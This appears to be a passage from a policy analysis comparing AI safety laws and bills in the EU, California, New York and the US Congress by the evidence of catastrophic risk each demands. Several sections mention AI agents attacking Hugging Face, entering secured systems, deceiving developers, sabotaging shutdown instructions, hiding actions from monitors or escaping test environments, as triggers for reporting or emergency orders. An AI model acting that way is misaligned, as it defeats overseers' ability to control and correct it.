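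Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, and adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The timing supports his criticism. Anthropic kept its promises while the burden was reasonable, then rewrote the most demanding one before it had to pause. Its argument about competitors may be correct, but it could have foreseen them in 2023.

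Anthropic mostly added duties to provide information. It now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also promises to publish safety goals and publicly grade itself against them. The company found it easier to promise reports than a pause, which fits Casper and colleagues' view that process rules are less burdensome. This is also a reason not to expect reports alone to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

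A law would solve some of these problems. It could bind every major developer in a country, so a careful company would lose less by complying, though it might not bind foreign competitors. Anthropic also couldn't rewrite a law whenever it liked, the way it can rewrite its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which went through four more versions between April and July.

But a law would have the same difficulty with ambiguous tests. Anthropic now says it can't specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. One of its thresholds is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it. Anthropic instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that they have controlled the risk. It acknowledges that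 developers may differ over what counts as a good argument, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

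## What evidence do current AI laws and bills demand?

In the European Union and California, frontier developers take on legal duties once they have used a certain amount of computing power to train a model, even if no official has shown that the model is dangerous. European officials need a stronger case to restrict a model, and SB 53, California's frontier AI law, gives the state no power to restrict models. Congress is considering bills that would let the federal government suspend a model, but their sponsors disagree about what the government would have to show and whom it would have to convince.

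### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The most demanding duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model above its computing threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of showing this. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

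The Act's definition of risk includes the probability of a harm, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply, is more flexible about calculating that probability than the definition might suggest. The Code focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer works out how the harm could come about, which amounts to a threat model, and then estimates its likelihood and severity.

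The Code requires a threat model and an estimate of the risk, but the estimate may be in words instead of numbers. A developer could give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or it could write "unlikely" and "high impact". Allowing words is sensible when nobody can supply a reliable number, although words such as "moderate" are ambiguous.

Developers who follow the Code also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, add a safety margin, and hold back a model whose risk exceeds that limit. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West's complaint that companies set their own thresholds applies here too, although the Commission can examine a company's reasoning. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

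The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a developer that refuses. Neither phrase specifies a probability. EU judges would probably interpret both phrases in light of the *Pfizer* ruling on antibiotics in animal feed, which barred action based on a purely hypothetical risk.

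### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

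SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for the probability of that harm. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks or misleading the public, but SB 53 does not let it block a model for being dangerous. California kept much of the evidence-gathering in SB 1047 but dropped the ban on release.

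The law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts even if nobody is injured, but only if its behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might therefore not have to be reported unless investigators found deception of that kind.

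On 9 September 2026, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI supported the law. Common rules for auditors could address a concern raised by Bommasani and colleagues, that audits are hard to judge.

New York came close to passing a stricter law. The first version of its RAISE Act would have required developers to take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion of damage. Salib (2025) defended the bill in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* against critics who thought these terms too vague. He argued that every law contains some vague terms, and that a broad standard has advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions.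 A company can choose the cheapest effective safeguard, and a court can consider evidence that didn't exist when the legislature voted.

Before the RAISE Act became final, New York rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely and removed the duty to prevent unreasonable risks. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. As in California, the legislature found it easier to agree on duties to provide information than on a limit on risk.

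Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related frontier-safety statutes. Salib predicted in 2025 that states might copy one good law rather than each write an incompatible one. The resemblance between these laws supports his prediction and weakens the argument that Congress must override state laws to spare developers a confusing patchwork.

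### What the FRONTIER Act would ask of developers

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September. Crowell & Moring note that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

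The bill copies much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and adds duties as companies grow:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would also register, publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.
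- A developer that had spent at least $10 billion, and had revenue above $5 billion, would also hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by Commerce, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The middle group would be audited on whether they keep their promises, while the largest companies would be judged on whether their promises are adequate. A company could release a model without the verifier's approval, so neither check is a licence. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't extend the rules to a small company that had built a dangerous model cheaply.

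The bill also includes a marginal-risk test, which excludes the risk from information that people can find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot exclude a risk just because an older AI model provides similar information, but this clause covers only information. For weapons, the bill counts assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from a free, downloadable model is publicly available.

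### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

The verifier would have to decide whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. None of the other proposals comes as close to requiring a quantified risk estimate.

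Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, and the only catastrophe it might cause would do $100 billion of damage. The benefits outweigh the expected damage if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent. If experts put the chance anywhere between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the model passes on every estimate. The verifier doesn't need an exact probability here because the test is so lenient.

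A model with $5 billion of benefits would pass the test even if it were certain to cause a $2 billion accident every year. Because the test compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, the definition also wouldn't require the developer of a model that passed to spend $1 million on a precaution that prevented $500 million of expected damage. The US nuclear safety goals, by contrast, limit the risk to people who live near a reactor, however much electricity it produces.

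The test is hard to apply to the largest harms. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the same model would pass only if its yearly chance of causing that catastrophe were below 0.02 per cent, and nobody can tell whether it is.

The bill lets verifiers choose their own methods. Each would submit a plan of its tests and measures to Commerce, which would grant a licence only if it found the plan adequate. Commerce could revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved proved not to be acceptably safe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a fixed list of tests in a statute. That is plausible, but developers would choose and pay their own verifier and may prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to limit this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and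 Congress's auditors to report on the market every year.

A verifier that found a company's precautions inadequate would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill has no express penalty for a company that replies on time and then does very little, although Commerce could write rules requiring corrections in some circumstances. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

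### When could the government suspend a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would also cover a model still in training or one that only the company's own staff use. The process would have several stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
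2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings and reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

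The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence" or require a probability at any stage. If Commerce has published relevant methods, the secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but can issue a provisional order without an assessment. The government can therefore act on partial evidence for a few weeks, but must then justify a longer suspension. Every order must also state the conditions for lifting it, so the developer knows what it has to prove.

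The "imminent" standard may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which could describe either the disaster or the risk. Suppose a model now gives terrorists useful help with a weapon that would take them three years to build. The risk is arguably present today, even though the disaster is years away. A secretary who wanted to act early could rely on that reading, while a developer would argue that "imminent" must mean the harm itself is close. The sponsors could avoid this dispute by saying which they mean.

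A developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the judge would ask whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and wouldn't decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the case.

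The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic's draft would instead require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before anyone suspended a model. This protects developers better against a mistaken or politically motivated secretary, but it could delay action if a model were already causing damage. The two proposals require similarly severe harm, so they differ mainly over who decides whether to suspend a model.

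Both proposals would make their process the only way for federal officials to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The government can already restrict models in other ways. For example, Anthropic stopped access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the controls. Officials who use a law written for another purpose may not have to produce any evidence about catastrophic risk, so a clear procedure could benefit developers as well as the public.

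### Bills that respond to incidents or require tests

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would instead rely on evidence of an incident. Large developers would have to keep the ability to limit or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after determining that a "covered incident" had happened. Such an incident could be unintended conduct by an AI system that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. Behaviour that hurt nobody could also qualify, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitors.

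Officials would have to show that something had already happened, which is usually easier than showing what might happen, but the first incident might be the catastrophe. The behavioural triggers reduce this problem because they could reveal a danger before anyone was hurt, but some are very broad. One covers a system that pursues a goal its developer never intended, which could describe an agent that reorganises the wrong folder. For such cases, the bill relies on its requirement that each order be proportionate to the incident.

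Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill in 2025 that would require federal testing of the most powerful AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test the models for the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or attacks on infrastructure. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Hawley said the tests would better inform Congress and the public about the risks.

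That is a way to obtain evidence, but a developer that didn't take part couldn't release its model. The government could therefore keep a model off the market without finding that it was dangerous. This is reasonable if the tests are quick and the department has enough staff. If the department were slow, safe models might wait for months, and the duty to provide evidence would work much like a licensing requirement.

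The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. According to Crowell & Moring, it would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until the government set up a new safety agency. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Agents have already entered secured systems without permission. A ban based on abilities doesn't require proof of harm, so its supporters must argue that the abilities themselves are too dangerous to allow.

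### The Senate talks and the duty of care

Senate Republican leader John Thune has worked on a bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune said in July that it would address "catastrophic risks", and Klobuchar wants companies to work with government experts to test their models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating harms from their models.

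This resembles a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a separate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would impose such a duty on developers and businesses that deploy AI. The law firm thinks it would move AI rules towards product liability, under which manufacturers may have to pay people injured by their faulty products.

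American courts have long applied duties of care without exact probabilities. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if a precaution would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. This is the same comparison used in break-even analysis. Judges and juries rarely have these figures, so they usually ask what a sensible company would have done.

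A duty of care can therefore adapt as evidence improves, and a developer can't escape it by arguing that nobody has calculated the risk. But courts mostly apply it after somebody has been hurt, when they can hear evidence of what went wrong, so, like punishing misuse, it works poorly for a harm as large as an epidemic. Unless a law also lets officials ask a court to intervene early, the duty prevents such a disaster only if the threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful.

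The talks haven't produced an agreement. In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself.

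The dispute may have been more about enforcement than evidence of danger. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report that Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. The report relies on unnamed sources, but the objection fits Anthropic's own draft, which gives the final decision to a judge.

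### The White House Accord and the opposition

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. AP reports that the accord left open later regulation but largely relied on voluntary steps, including internal and external safety audits. An external audit could produce useful evidence, but a company that disliked the result could end the arrangement without breaking a law. The government also gained no power to stop a model.

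In a post quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, which he meant as a reason for suspicion. It could equally be a reason to take the leaders seriously, since people don't usually exaggerate the dangers of their own products when doing so would ruin them. The suspicion is more reasonable if the rules would hurt smaller competitors more than the leaders' own companies.

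In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that favoured it. The charge is worth checking against each bill, but it is weak against rules that apply only to companies that have spent billions on AI, because start-ups would be exempt.

Neither man has said what evidence would change his mind, so their position differs from Zoe Lofgren's objection to SB 1047, which a demonstrated danger and a reliable test could have answered. House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument is closer to the usual case for waiting. He warned against smothering innovation and said Congress shouldn't rush.

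The administration can also oppose state laws without Congress. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) lists several measures that the election left in place. They include the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, which can challenge state AI laws in court, and a June order to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers.

### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they can't pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, where Democrats will have 259 seats. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts hearings and investigations first, and says bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have an advantage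 in the Senate.

The FRONTIER Act may not remain bipartisan. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, but the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets, it will have to be introduced again.

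On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would be in a final law or whether it should override state rules. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that Democrats try to align their proposals with the framework the White House sent Congress in March. That might avoid a veto, but the framework's main requests, such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

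The new Congress will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. It will also have more influence over companies, even without a new law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse, but that would be awkward once those leaders can issue subpoenas.

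### Did the summer's incidents change the standard?

In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on the bill they had introduced a year earlier. They wrote that the attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to damage computer infrastructure. The attacks strengthened their argument, but the bill had from the start required tests without proof of danger.

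Much of the new urgency came from a warning rather than a measurement. The Straits Times reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, lawmakers reacted more widely than before. His former colleague Evan Hubinger added his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. That figure has the same weaknesses as earlier estimates of extinction risk, but several Republicans still joined the calls for new rules.

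The incidents seem to have influenced what some legislators consider a reason to act. The Kill Switch Act, which Anadolu Agency links to a recent incident, would let officials intervene after a model resisted control, even if nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of any loss of control, without SB 53's condition that someone be injured. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of reportable incident don't require harm, and suggests that one of them covers any model that breaks out of its test environment.

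But the summer's incidents probably don't explain the FRONTIER Act's definition. The bill's text is dated 22 July, two days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and the sponsors had already circulated a draft. The bill's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have sped up the slowest part of that case either. The 72 hours begin when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise its own agents' role.

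The incidents mainly made legislators more willing to pass rules they already favoured. The clearest change is that some legislators now accept an observed failure to control a misbehaving agent as enough for a report or even an emergency order. The incidents provided no new evidence about biological attacks, and the bills didn't require a demonstrated attack either before or after the incidents.

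### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers the duties | Evidence from developers | Power to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | Mainly computing power | Tests, threat models, risk estimates in words or numbers, incident reports | Commission can seek safeguards on a "serious and substantiated concern", or withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate" |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Computing power, with more duties for large companies | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | None for dangerousness |
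| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | None for dangerousness |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Computing power, revenue and AI spending | Reports and audits; for the largest companies, a judgement that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk and have "adequate evidence" if challenged |
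| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Being a covered developer | Tests, safety plans, model and incident reports | A judge must find an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Cost of computing power and revenue | Ability to shut models down, and records after an order | Homeland Security must determine that an incident has occurred |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Computing power | Access to models and data for federal tests | No release without taking part; no finding of danger needed |
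| White House Accord (voluntary) | A company's signature | Internal and external audits | None |

None of these laws and bills requires a government to wait for a quantified risk estimate. Duties to test and report generally depend on the size of the model or company, while most powers to suspend a model require officials to show a specific danger or incident. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction between process rules and substantive rules. The main exception is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would block a release over missing information alone.

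The standards for restricting a model are all qualitative, using words such as "substantiated", "imminent" and "adequate". Several of the laws and bills define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage, but none specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before the government can act.
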